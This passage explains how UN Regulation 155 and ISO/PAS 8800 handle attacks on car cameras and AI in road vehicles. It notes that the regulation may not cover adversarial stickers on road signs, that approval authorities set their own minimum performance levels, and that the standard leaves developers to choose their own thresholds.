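It is unclear whether the regulation covers a sticker on a road sign, since it defines cybersecurity as protection from "cyber threats to electrical or electronic components" and the sticker changes the camera's image without touching the car. Comparing data from different sources, one of the suggested safeguards, would still help against such a sticker.

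Regulation 155 requires tests but sets no pass mark. Each approval authority must tell the others which minimum performance levels it has adopted, so the levels could differ between countries. Manufacturers must report at least once a year on the attacks they have detected. These reports could eventually show how common attacks on car cameras are, but they go to the authorities, and the regulation does not require anyone to publish them.

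*Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024), from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), covers AI in mass-produced road vehicles other than mopeds. A company can use it to argue that its system poses no unreasonable risk. According to ISO, it focuses on machine learning in general and does not detail particular methods such as deep neural networks. A 2024 ISO draft has a clause on "metrics, measurements and threshold design", which suggests that developers choose their own thresholds instead of meeting a common one.
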